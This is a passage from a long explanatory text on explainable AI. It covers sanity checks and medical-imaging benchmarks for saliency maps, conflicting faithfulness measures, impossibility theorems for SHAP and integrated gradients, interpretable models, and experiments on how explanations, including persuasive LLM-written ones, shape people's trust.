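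The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should have. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network and gives crisper pictures, showed no change, either alone or combined with Grad-CAM. The result for integrated gradients was mixed. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the label soon bore no relation to those in the original map. Integrated gradients multiplies each slope by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the shapes in the image show through even when the slopes are noise.

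In the second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. The gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

A saliency map that looks the same for a trained network and a scrambled one is not evidence of what the trained network learned. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which outlines objects without any model, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They warned that confirmation bias may lead people who see the outline of the right object to mistake it for the reason behind the prediction.

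Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later questioned whether the tests were fair, because the test photographs mostly showed one centred object. Even an untrained network may respond to such an object, so similar maps for trained and untrained networks could both be correct. They built images that paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation passed this test, highlighting just the espresso for the trained network but both pictures for the untrained one.

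Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) described two more problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The tests give higher scores to maps that change more, so a map of pure random noise gets an excellent score. They also score a faithful map lower for correctly staying the same. Scrambling the top layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if those lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after. When the team instead blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did clearly better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

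These objections weaken the case for banning a method because it failed, but they don't help someone interpret a map of an ordinary photograph. If a scrambled network would give the same map, that person can't use it to learn what this network learned, even if the map happens to be correct. Sarpong and Commey now treat passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. Passing may not even be necessary, because the result can depend on how one measures similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 after full scrambling, which looks like a clear failure. Yet the top tenth of image patches before and after scrambling overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give.

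### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Saliency maps for chest X-rays can also be checked against radiologists' markings of where a disease is. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference markings, and a separate group supplied a human benchmark. One measure was the hit rate, which is how often the brightest point of a map falls inside the reference marking. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than the human benchmark. It did worst on small, scattered or irregularly shaped findings. Good classification did not guarantee good maps. The model was excellent at detecting devices such as tubes and pacemakers, but Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

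*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) compared saliency maps with a single picture, made by averaging all the pneumothorax markings in the training and validation data and used as the "map" for every patient. On a scale where 1 is perfect, this picture scored 0.142, as well as or better than most of the saliency methods. The best saliency method scored 0.224, and a network trained directly on the markings scored 0.404.

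More recent models have not solved the problem. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) tested 11 models with five methods, including all three described above. If a marking covered 700 pixels, they took the map's 700 highest-ranked pixels and calculated what fraction fell inside it. The rough chance level is the share of the image that the markings cover, which is what a map of random noise would score on average.

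| Images | Share of image marked (chance level) | Lowest and highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 29.7% | 29.3% to 45.8% |
| Chest X-rays, COVID-19 | 18.1% | 19.5% to 37.7% |
| Chest X-rays, pneumothorax | 1.4% | 0.9% to 3.3% |

For pneumothorax, many maps were no better than noise, although most models classified the images fairly well. Larger models did not reliably produce better maps. The maps did poorly partly because the pneumothorax markings were small, averaging 709 pixels, which is less than a single 32 × 32 cell of a typical Grad-CAM grid. Cedro and Chlebus also suggest that the models may have relied on cues outside the markings, in which case a map that missed the disease could still accurately show what the model used.

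*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) uses a thought experiment to show why this matters. In it, a network detects fractures entirely from the letter "R" or "L" on the film, because every fracture in its training data came with an "R". A map that highlighted the letter would be faithful but would never hit a fracture, so it would score lower than a map that highlighted bones at random and sometimes hit one.

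Their own model helps separate the two explanations. It cuts the X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately and averages the results, so its map shows the actual calculation. It classified the ten findings almost exactly as well as a standard network. Its average hit rate was 0.485, against 0.376 for Grad-CAM on the standard network and 0.814 for a radiologist. Since the map shows each square's actual contribution, the gap between the model and the radiologist must have other causes. The squares are coarse, and radiologists mark the whole of an enlarged heart, whereas a model may need only its edges. But some of the gap probably arises because a model can classify well using evidence outside the diseased area.

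Saliency maps sometimes highlight the right area. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Grad-CAM's brightest point matched radiologists' markings in 91% of 912 lung scans, and the highlighted areas overlapped well with the tumours. The lesions it missed were typically tiny or faint. Results from one task don't carry over to another.

### Planting a shortcut

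Researchers can get a firmer answer by deciding in advance what the model will rely on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital's tag to every image of a child who had not reached puberty. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they made the same change to clean images and checked that more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class paired with that change in training.

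When the researchers knew what to look for, the maps could reveal the tag and the stripes, but they were less effective for the blur. Without images containing the shortcut, the maps gave no conclusive sign that anything was wrong. They also highlighted a shortcut that the network did not use. In a separate study, 200 people judged whether a dog-breed classifier was fit for use. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, and the saliency maps were not effective even for those who had.

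Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, examined the false alarms more closely. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats carried a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, so the watermark didn't help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. Only the networks trained on the first version learned to rely on the watermark, and their performance fell sharply when it no longer helped predict the animal.

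The maps barely reflected this difference. Across five methods, including integrated gradients but not Grad-CAM, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance its area received. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, as some had in 2018. Networks trained without watermarks performed slightly worse on images with one, so the highlighting may reflect a real effect on the network. But a developer who took the highlighting as proof of a learned shortcut would be wrong in two of the three cases.

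Other studies are more encouraging. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides images into meaningful parts, such as object and background, and tabulates how much each part contributes across many images. The tables revealed planted shortcuts even when only a small fraction of images contained them. This is promising for developers, who can examine thousands of maps, but not for a doctor who has only one patient's scan.

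Some shortcuts have no specific location for a saliency map to highlight. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes medical models that relied on the make of the scanner, and Alzheimer's classifiers that used signs of a patient's sex and race that people cannot see in the scan. If such a signal runs through the whole image, the highlighting may spread evenly or fall on the brain for reasons unrelated to the disease.

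### Why a map on the right organ can still mislead

A saliency map shows where the influential pixels are, but not which pattern in them changed the score. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of the condition often include one, and a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Wienholt and colleagues show an X-ray that their models wrongly labelled as pneumothorax. Four kinds of map all highlighted the chest tube, which helped to reveal the mistake. But when a patient has both a tube and a collapsed lung, the two may lie close together, and a blurred patch over that side of the chest would look as if the model had detected the collapse. The same model could then miss untreated cases, where doctors most need the warning, because those patients don't have a tube yet.

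A Grad-CAM map cannot show which feature made a region bright, because the formula adds the weighted feature maps together. Suppose one feature map responds to tubes and another to the edge of a collapsed lung, and both have the same weight. A cell with a strong tube pattern and no lung edge will be as bright as a cell with an equally strong lung edge and no tube. A radiologist who knows what a collapsed lung looks like will naturally assume that the model responded to the lung edge. This may help explain why a review of 51 studies, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), links such explanations more often to better opinions of a system than to better decisions. A developer could check whether the model relied on the tube by digitally removing it and running the model again, but a doctor who has only the map cannot.

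## When an explanation carries information about the model

Removing part of an input and running the model again, as a developer could do with the chest tube, is also the usual way to measure faithfulness. Researchers disagree about what to remove and which results count as success, so an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another. More generally, others have proved that if a model may be arbitrarily complicated, people can receive a correctly calculated explanation of one decision and still learn nothing reliable about how the model treats other cases.

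### Three measures that conflict

Shanklin and colleagues compare three common measures. In all of them, s(x) is the model's score in favour of the output in question, such as the probability of a refusal. Infidelity treats attributions as predictions. The tester changes the input by various amounts I and checks whether the attributions correctly predict the change in the score:

infidelity = average over I of ( φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )²

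Here φ is the list of attributions, and φ·I is the sum of the attributions, each multiplied by the change in its feature. Lower infidelity is better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness apply to explanations that name a few features as the reasons:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the named features kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the named features removed)

Ideally, an explanation has a low sufficiency score, meaning the named features are enough to keep the model's score up, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning the model's score falls without them.

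The refused loan applicant shows that an explanation can do perfectly on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness. Let s be the number of points by which an application falls short of the top score of 90, so that a higher s favours refusal. She scores 50, so s is 40. To remove a feature, the tester gives it the value that the best possible applicant has. Suppose the lender names her high debt as the only reason for refusal. If the tester keeps only the high debt and removes everything else, the application still scores 50, so sufficiency is 40 − 40 = 0, a perfect result. If the tester removes only the high debt, the application again scores 50, because her address history is still short. Comprehensiveness is therefore also 0, the worst possible result here.

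Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their example is an invented model with four features and a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points. They compare three sets of attributions, taking the two features with the highest attributions in each set as the reasons.

| Explanation | Attributions | Features named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
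|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Q | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| R | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. P has a perfect infidelity score because its attributions match the four drops exactly, but it ranks last on the other two measures. Part of the conflict comes from a single run of the model. Keeping only features 1 and 2 is the same as removing features 3 and 4, and the model then scores 1. That result counts against P on sufficiency and in favour of R on comprehensiveness.

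Infidelity also depends on which changes the tester tries. With the best possible applicant as the baseline, SHAP assigns the refused applicant −20 for her debt and −20 for her address history. Each attribution is wrong by 20 points if the tester changes one of these at a time, but the predicted gain of 40 is correct if the tester changes both together.

### What someone claims by giving an explanation

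Shanklin and colleagues argue that these conflicts arise because faithfulness is incompletely specified. An explanation is faithful if it is accurate, but readers can check its accuracy only if it makes a definite claim. Naming the applicant's debt as the reason could mean that the debt was enough for a refusal, which is true, or that it was necessary for one, which is false. A list of attributions is just as ambiguous. People can read it as a prediction of what changing each feature would do, as a ranking of the features, or only as a selection of the top few.

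They consider two other sources of disagreement. Researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or might be measuring the same quantity with different amounts of error. To test these possibilities, they rewrote eight existing measures in a common form. All eight check a claim against the model's outputs, which suggests a shared idea of faithfulness. But each defines its own quantity, so more careful measurement would not make their results agree. The measures differ in which altered inputs they use, which responses count in the explanation's favour and how they combine the results.

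Under this account, a company could choose whichever reading made its explanations look best. Shanklin and colleagues reply that the company must justify its choice by the setting, including the rules on disclosure and the purpose of the explanation. When they tried this on credit refusal notices, the setting supported some choices and left others open, so this requirement limits the company's freedom but doesn't remove it. At a minimum, anyone who reports that an explanation is "90% faithful" should state which claim they tested.

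### How SHAP and LIME score on real data

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested the claim that features with larger attributions have larger effects on the prediction. They shifted each feature by the same amount, recorded how far the prediction moved and compared the two rankings. Random attributions had a rank correlation of about 0.

They trained 85 models on Californian house prices and 85 on red wine quality, and kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 models for houses and 27 for wine.

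| Test | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between attribution and effect | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Cases where the top feature failed to move the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |

The wine data has eleven correlated chemical measurements, which Spieker and colleagues think made the ranking harder. The attributions were still much better than random. But for about a quarter of the wine predictions, using SHAP to choose between the top and bottom features would have gained nothing or led to the wrong choice. On both datasets, 26% to 33% of the features that the methods marked as nearly irrelevant still noticeably affected the prediction or the explanation.

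The researchers also compared pairs of models for which SHAP ranked different features first. One would expect each model to be more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was, but this failed for 76% of such pairs on the housing data and 66% on the wine data. Many of the apparent differences between models may therefore have come from the explanation method.

LIME's higher correlations do not show that it is better in general, because the test changed one feature at a time by a fixed amount, which suits a method that estimates local slopes. SHAP values compare a case with a whole population, so even exact values measure something different from what the test measures. Spieker and colleagues also caution that a failed test does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong, because features can interact and the lowest-ranked feature may still matter.

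### Why attributions that add up can still mislead

SHAP and integrated gradients share two properties that their supporters present as strengths. Both are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its baseline output. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's contribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that any method with both properties can fail to beat guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves near a case.

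A model with one feature is enough to show the problem. Suppose the baseline is x = 0 and the case is x = 1, and consider two possible models:

- Model 1: f(x) = x
- Model 2: f(x) = 3x up to x = 0.5, and 2 − x after that

Both models give 0 for the baseline and 1 for the case, so completeness forces the attribution to be +1 in both. But increasing x slightly from 1 raises the output of model 1 and lowers the output of model 2, so someone who sees only the +1 cannot tell which way the output will move.

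The general theorem covers any rule for reading attributions. Suppose the rule is meant to decide whether a model behaves in one way near the case, such as rising with income, or in another way, such as falling. Let p be the rule's lowest success rate among all models that behave in the first way, and q its lowest success rate among all those that behave in the second. (In statistics, these are the specificity and sensitivity of a test.) Then

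p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0 = 1. No way of reading the attributions can guarantee a better sum.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the question is about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ordinary neural networks can. One can then fix the model's behaviour near the case and adjust it further away, where part of the baseline lies, until the attribution takes any desired value. The theorem does not cover the loan formula because the formula's features are yes or no, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof would work for features with more than a few possible values.

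The plain gradient does not have this weakness, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the case itself. It can reliably show whether a sufficiently small change matters, but it can fail too when the change is larger.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. Suppose the question is whether changing a feature by up to δ can move the output by at least ε. The tester picks n random values in that range and runs the model on each. If the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, they calculate that the chance of detecting a real effect is

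1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance of detecting a 1% effect from a 5% change in one feature. The number of runs needed rises exponentially if several features can change together, and for ten features Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a 90% chance. That is feasible for a lender or an auditor with access to the model, but an applicant who has only her refusal notice cannot run the model at all.

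### A definition of an informative explanation

Günther and colleagues ask how much a person could possibly learn from an explanation. They begin with all the models she considers possible. Her own result rules out every model that would have given her a different result, which leaves a set called F_predict. The explanation then rules out any remaining model that would have had a different explanation, which leaves a smaller set, F_explain.

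Ruling out a few models is not enough, because those that remain might still allow every possible treatment of other people. So Günther and colleagues draw a random sample S of other cases. They call the explanation informative if, with some probability above zero,

F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S

An explanation carries information about the model when it rules out at least one previously possible pattern of predictions for the sampled cases. This requirement is stronger than faithfulness. "Your score is 50 because the model gave you 50" is faithful, but it rules out nothing beyond what the score already ruled out.

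They prove that a gradient explanation is uninformative if all one knows about the model is that it is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere. A version with one feature shows how the proof works. Let f be the true model and x₀ the case explained. Let g be any other differentiable function with g(x₀) = f(x₀), so that it gives the same result for this case. Now draw a finite sample of other cases. If the feature is continuous, the chance that any of them falls exactly on x₀ is zero, so there is some distance r within which no sampled case lies. Define

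h(x) = g(x) + [f′(x₀) − g′(x₀)] × (x − x₀) × u(x)

where u(x) = (1 − (x − x₀)²/r²)² within distance r of x₀, and u(x) = 0 further away. The new function h has three relevant properties:

- At x₀ the added term is zero, so h gives the same result as f.
- The slope of h at x₀ is g′(x₀) + f′(x₀) − g′(x₀) = f′(x₀), so h also has the same explanation as f.
- Beyond distance r the added term vanishes, so h agrees with g on every sampled case.

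g could be any differentiable function that gives the right result at x₀, so every pattern of predictions that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it. For example, an applicant might correctly learn that her score rises with her income, even if it rises only for the first $10 of extra income and falls after that.

A limit on how steep the model can be doesn't solve the problem, because the slope could still reverse within a tiny distance. A limit on how quickly the slope can change does. If the slope at x₀ is m and changes by at most β per unit, then an increase of d guarantees

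f(x₀ + d) ≥ f(x₀) + md − βd²/2

Suppose an applicant's score rises by 2 points per $1,000 of income, and this rate changes by at most 0.1 for each further $1,000. If nothing else changes, a $10,000 raise must add at least 15 points, and any raise below $40,000 must increase her score. The slope is useful here because she also knows a limit on how fast it can change.

The results for SHAP follow the same pattern. Exact SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with the case explained. If the features are continuous, a random sample will almost certainly contain no such cases, so a decision tree of unlimited depth can give the sampled cases any outputs and still have the same SHAP values. A tree of depth K can give at most 2ᴷ different outputs, or eight at depth three. If the sampled cases already include all of these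 outputs, the tree cannot also match arbitrary SHAP values. SHAP is therefore informative for someone who knows that the tree is shallow.

Collecting explanations for more people does not help. Günther and colleagues prove that the negative results for gradients and SHAP still hold for any finite number of explanations, because a complicated enough model can match each one in a separate tiny region.

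### How much the proofs matter for models in use

Both sets of proofs concern what an explanation can guarantee. A lender's model was trained on real data, and nobody designed it to defeat its explanations, so it may be much better behaved than the functions in the proofs. The results of Spieker and colleagues support this view. The rank correlations on the housing data were above 0.6, but they would have been close to zero if attributions carried no usable evidence about trained models.

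However, attributions did worse when Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on trained models. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output would respond noticeably to the feature at all. They checked the answers by changing the features and running the networks. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

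These findings are compatible with the housing results because the models and questions were different. Spieker and colleagues used tree ensembles and asked only which features had larger effects, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues asked, among other things, about the direction of the effect. Together, the results suggest that attributions sometimes contain good evidence about trained models, but users can't tell in advance when, so they have to test the method on their own model and question.

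The definition of an informative explanation is demanding because it counts only what a person can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are very probable to future work. Their proofs also assume continuous features, but real records often contain repeated values, such as 24 months at an address. A sample of applicants may then include people who share a value with the refused applicant, in which case the argument about SHAP does not work as it stands.

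The definition is lenient because an explanation can meet it by restricting the model's behaviour only in a tiny region, or only on an enormous sample. For a tree of depth 20, the SHAP proof relies on a sample that uses up as many as a million endpoints. Günther and colleagues describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and accept that uninformative explanations can help developers explore data or find bugs. The lack of a guarantee matters more to patients and borrowers, who usually can't check whether a hint is misleading.

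### Using a model that people can read

Rudin proposes using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. By Günther and colleagues' definition, publishing the loan formula is the most informative explanation possible, because only one model is consistent with the formula. The applicant could see that she needs both lower debt and a longer address history, which she could not have learned from any of the attributions in the earlier tables.

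The case for using a simple model instead of an opaque one is strongest when a few meaningful features contain most of the useful information. In 2018, Dressel and Farid found that age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS did with all its factors. If a simple model does equally well, there is little reason to accept an opaque one and then argue about its explanations.

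Simple models do not always perform as well as complex ones, even on tabular data. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models across two datasets, including linear ones, but only large ensembles of trees came within 15% of the best error on either dataset. They did not try every kind of interpretable model, and a somewhat larger error may be acceptable if people can check the formula, but someone has to measure the increase in error for each task.

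Readability also comes in degrees. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli calls a model fathomable if a person can take in all of it at once, as with a simple linear formula. A long list of rules is only intelligible, because a person can inspect its parts but not hold the whole in mind. A neural network is neither, although a person can calculate every step.

Images and text are harder still. A scorecard with a line for each pixel would be simple but useless to read, and the meaning of a word depends on its neighbours. Designers can make part of an image model readable, as in the chest X-ray model that scores 64 squares separately. But a neural network still produces each score, so a doctor can see where the evidence was but not what it was. Rudin has promoted image models that compare parts of a picture with stored examples. People can see which example matched, but not always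 which similarities produced the match.

### Explanations with a known error rate

Another response is to keep the black box and attach a measured error to each explanation. Koriche and colleagues define the relevance error of an explanation that names a set of features S:

relevance error = probability that f(z) ≠ f(x), given that z matches x on S

Here z is a random case. They give the example of an approved borrower. Guaranteeing approval might take six conditions, including account age, citizenship and length of employment. An explanation that mentions only income and debt-to-income ratio is easier to absorb, but it might have a relevance error of 2%, meaning that 2% of the applicants who match the borrower on those two conditions would be refused.

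For the refused applicant, "because she has a steady income" has a relevance error of 25% if all eight applications are equally likely, since one of the four applicants with steady incomes gets a loan. "Because her debt is high" and "because her address history is short" both have an error of zero, since the lender refuses every applicant with either problem. But she couldn't learn from either explanation that she has to change both things.

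Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is computationally out of reach for neural networks in general. Koriche and colleagues therefore minimise something easier to estimate, the fidelity error, which is the average squared gap between a simple linear explanation and the model. For these linear explanations, the matching cases are those to which the explanation assigns the same value. They prove that

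relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−λ))ᵏ × fidelity error

where k is the maximum number of features in the explanation and λ controls how closely the sampled cases cluster around the original. With two features, the multiplier is 4 if all cases count equally and about 1.3 if λ is 2. In their experiments, this approach consistently gave lower relevance errors than LIME. The guarantee is an average over whichever cases the user chose to sample, though, and the exceptions could all belong to one group of people.

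Günther and colleagues' definition is strict about error rates like these. They prove that a rule such as "applicants like this are refused" is informative if it holds without exception, even for arbitrarily deep trees. If it holds 98% of the time, it counts as uninformative, because the sampled cases might all be among the exceptions. Most people would still find the 98% rule useful, and they would be right if the cases they care about resemble those used to calculate the percentage.

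### Zerilli's defence of simplified explanations

Zerilli denies that an explanation must describe a model's inner workings. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that swayed the majority, such as a belief that the ban would protect local parks, and don't ask what happened in the members' brains. He argues that human brains are at least as opaque as neural networks, so if we accept such reasons from officials, we should usually accept similar ones for a machine that does an official's job.

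Zerilli sets two conditions. The explanation should be expressed in something like the beliefs and goals that people use to explain their own actions, which makes it short and meaningful. It should also let someone predict the system's outputs, including for new inputs, significantly better than chance. Prediction matters because it tests whether the reasons given actually influenced the outputs. Zerilli imagines a parole tool with a rule that inmates are high-risk if their offence is above 8 on a scale of seriousness and they are over 21. Together with similar rules about past offences and behaviour, this would let an observer predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with a category 7 offence will count as low-risk. The rules may greatly simplify the network and still be good enough to assess its decisions.

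This answers the demand for a complete description of the model well, but it helps less against the theorems, which concern the model's behaviour rather than its inner workings. Bilodeau et al. and Günther et al. show that attributions may not match what a model does in other cases, so testing has to show that an explanation deserves Zerilli's approval.

How accurate an explanation must be to pass that test also matters. SHAP's correlation of 0.29 on the wine data is far better than chance, but it would be a poor basis for an important choice. Zerilli adds that explanations of machines should be no less accurate than the reasons people give for their own decisions, but concedes that this may be impossible to measure. Suppose the lender's explanation is "we refuse people with high debt and approve everyone else". It correctly predicts six of the eight possible decisions, which is better than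 tossing a coin but no better than always predicting a refusal. One of its two mistakes is to predict that the refused applicant would be approved after paying down her debt.

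## Why people believe explanations that are wrong

Unlike the lender, the applicant can't run the formula again to find that mistake. She can only judge whether the explanation is clear and whether it fits what she already believes about lending, and "we refuse people with high debt" does well on both counts. Expertise helps only partly. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a doctor may recognise flawed reasoning where a lay reader finds the technical terms convincing. But this expertise only helps the doctor catch medical errors, and a medically sound explanation can still be wrong about how the model reached its decision.

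### Explanations with nothing in them

In a classic experiment on empty reasons, described in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had a researcher ask 120 people who were about to use a photocopier to let the researcher go first. Some people heard no reason, some heard a real one ("because I'm in a rush") and some heard an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). When the researcher had fewer pages than they did, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one. When the researcher had more pages, 24% agreed without a reason, 42% with the real reason and 24% with the empty one, so the empty reason made no difference. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often grant small favours without attending to what they hear. Benassi et al. (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, found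 the same pattern but disputed that it showed mindlessness.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of a diet app with 30 people, some of whom read empty explanations such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." They reported about as much trust as people who read real explanations, and more than people who got none. The app also recommended a salad for a woman who disliked salad. Four of the ten people with empty explanations chose it for her, and so did four of the ten with real ones, but none of the ten without explanations did. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports a study of detecting deceptive texts, in which highlighting even random words made people trust a model's predictions more, though highlighting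 the relevant words had a larger effect.

Other experiments found no such effect. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations never raised the trust people reported, and that none made people trust a plainly bad classifier. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether Eurovision songs had won or lost, and those who got bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI. People in both studies had something else to go on, either the classifier's visible mistakes or their own taste in songs, which someone waiting for a credit decision usually lacks.

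Asking people whether they like an explanation won't reveal that it is empty. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people practise choosing the best age to claim a US Social Security pension. After each practice problem, everyone saw the right answer. A third also got a useful explanation, and a third got an empty one. They then did ten more problems without help. People who had read useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had read empty ones, and earned larger bonuses than both other groups. Yet people rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying. A bank that surveyed customers about its refusal letters might get the same result.

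### An experiment on false trust

Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested how such arguments affect people who can't check the answer themselves. They gave high school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but few could solve the problems.

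Each person judged eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and lost 25 cents of a bonus for each misjudgment. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- **Answer only:** the problem and the model's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** also the working that the model generated before answering.
- **Summary:** also a short version of that working.
- **One-sided explanation:** also an argument for the answer, written by a second model under instructions to explain why it was correct, whether or not it was.
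- **For and against:** also arguments from the second model on both sides.

Their main measure was

false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

Since half the answers were wrong, someone who accepted everything would score 50%.

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
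| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Of the answers people accepted after reading a one-sided explanation, 43.9% were wrong, the highest rate among the four kinds of explanation. People also accepted the largest number of wrong answers after reading this kind. Both figures were the lowest in the study when people read arguments for and against.

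Palod and colleagues' figures don't quite support their conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative". False trust was highest among people who got no explanation. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 percentage points, but of right answers by about 14. Reasoning traces raised acceptance only of right answers. So people got some information from both, perhaps because the arguments for wrong answers were sometimes visibly weak.

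The study is also too small to support firm conclusions. Each condition produced about 100 judgments of wrong answers. If those judgments were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 14 points either way, and it is probably wider because each person made four of them. The share of wrong answers that people accepted differed by 11 points between one-sided and two-sided explanations, which could therefore be due to chance. The 3-point difference in false trust could easily be due to chance. The advantage of showing both sides is a promising hypothesis that needs to be tested in a larger experiment.

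The result was clearer when people were asked whether each explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The second model wrote the one-sided explanations without seeing how the first one got its answer, so people felt they understood a process that the text did not describe. That feeling also affected their judgments. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

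Other experiments suggest that arguments from language models can sway people without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions but did not improve their decisions on average. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that arguments for and against an answer can both shift how plausible people find it. Two-sided explanations therefore call for caution, because a model will argue against a right answer as readily as a wrong one. In one of Palod and colleagues' examples, the first model had solved an integral correctly. The argument against its answer listed possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half, none of which the model had made.

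### When readers can check

Explanations help more when people can test them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, with help from an AI. They got 48.5% right when they saw only its prediction and 72.5% right when they also saw an explanation from a language model. Explanations by human experts raised the figure only to 55.5%. LSAT questions test reasoning from a given text, so a reader can follow an explanation and look for a faulty step. Even so, people who read the language model's explanations corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

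*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which people could click to read two passages of evidence. Explanations did not increase overreliance on the AI compared with no explanation, and people often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

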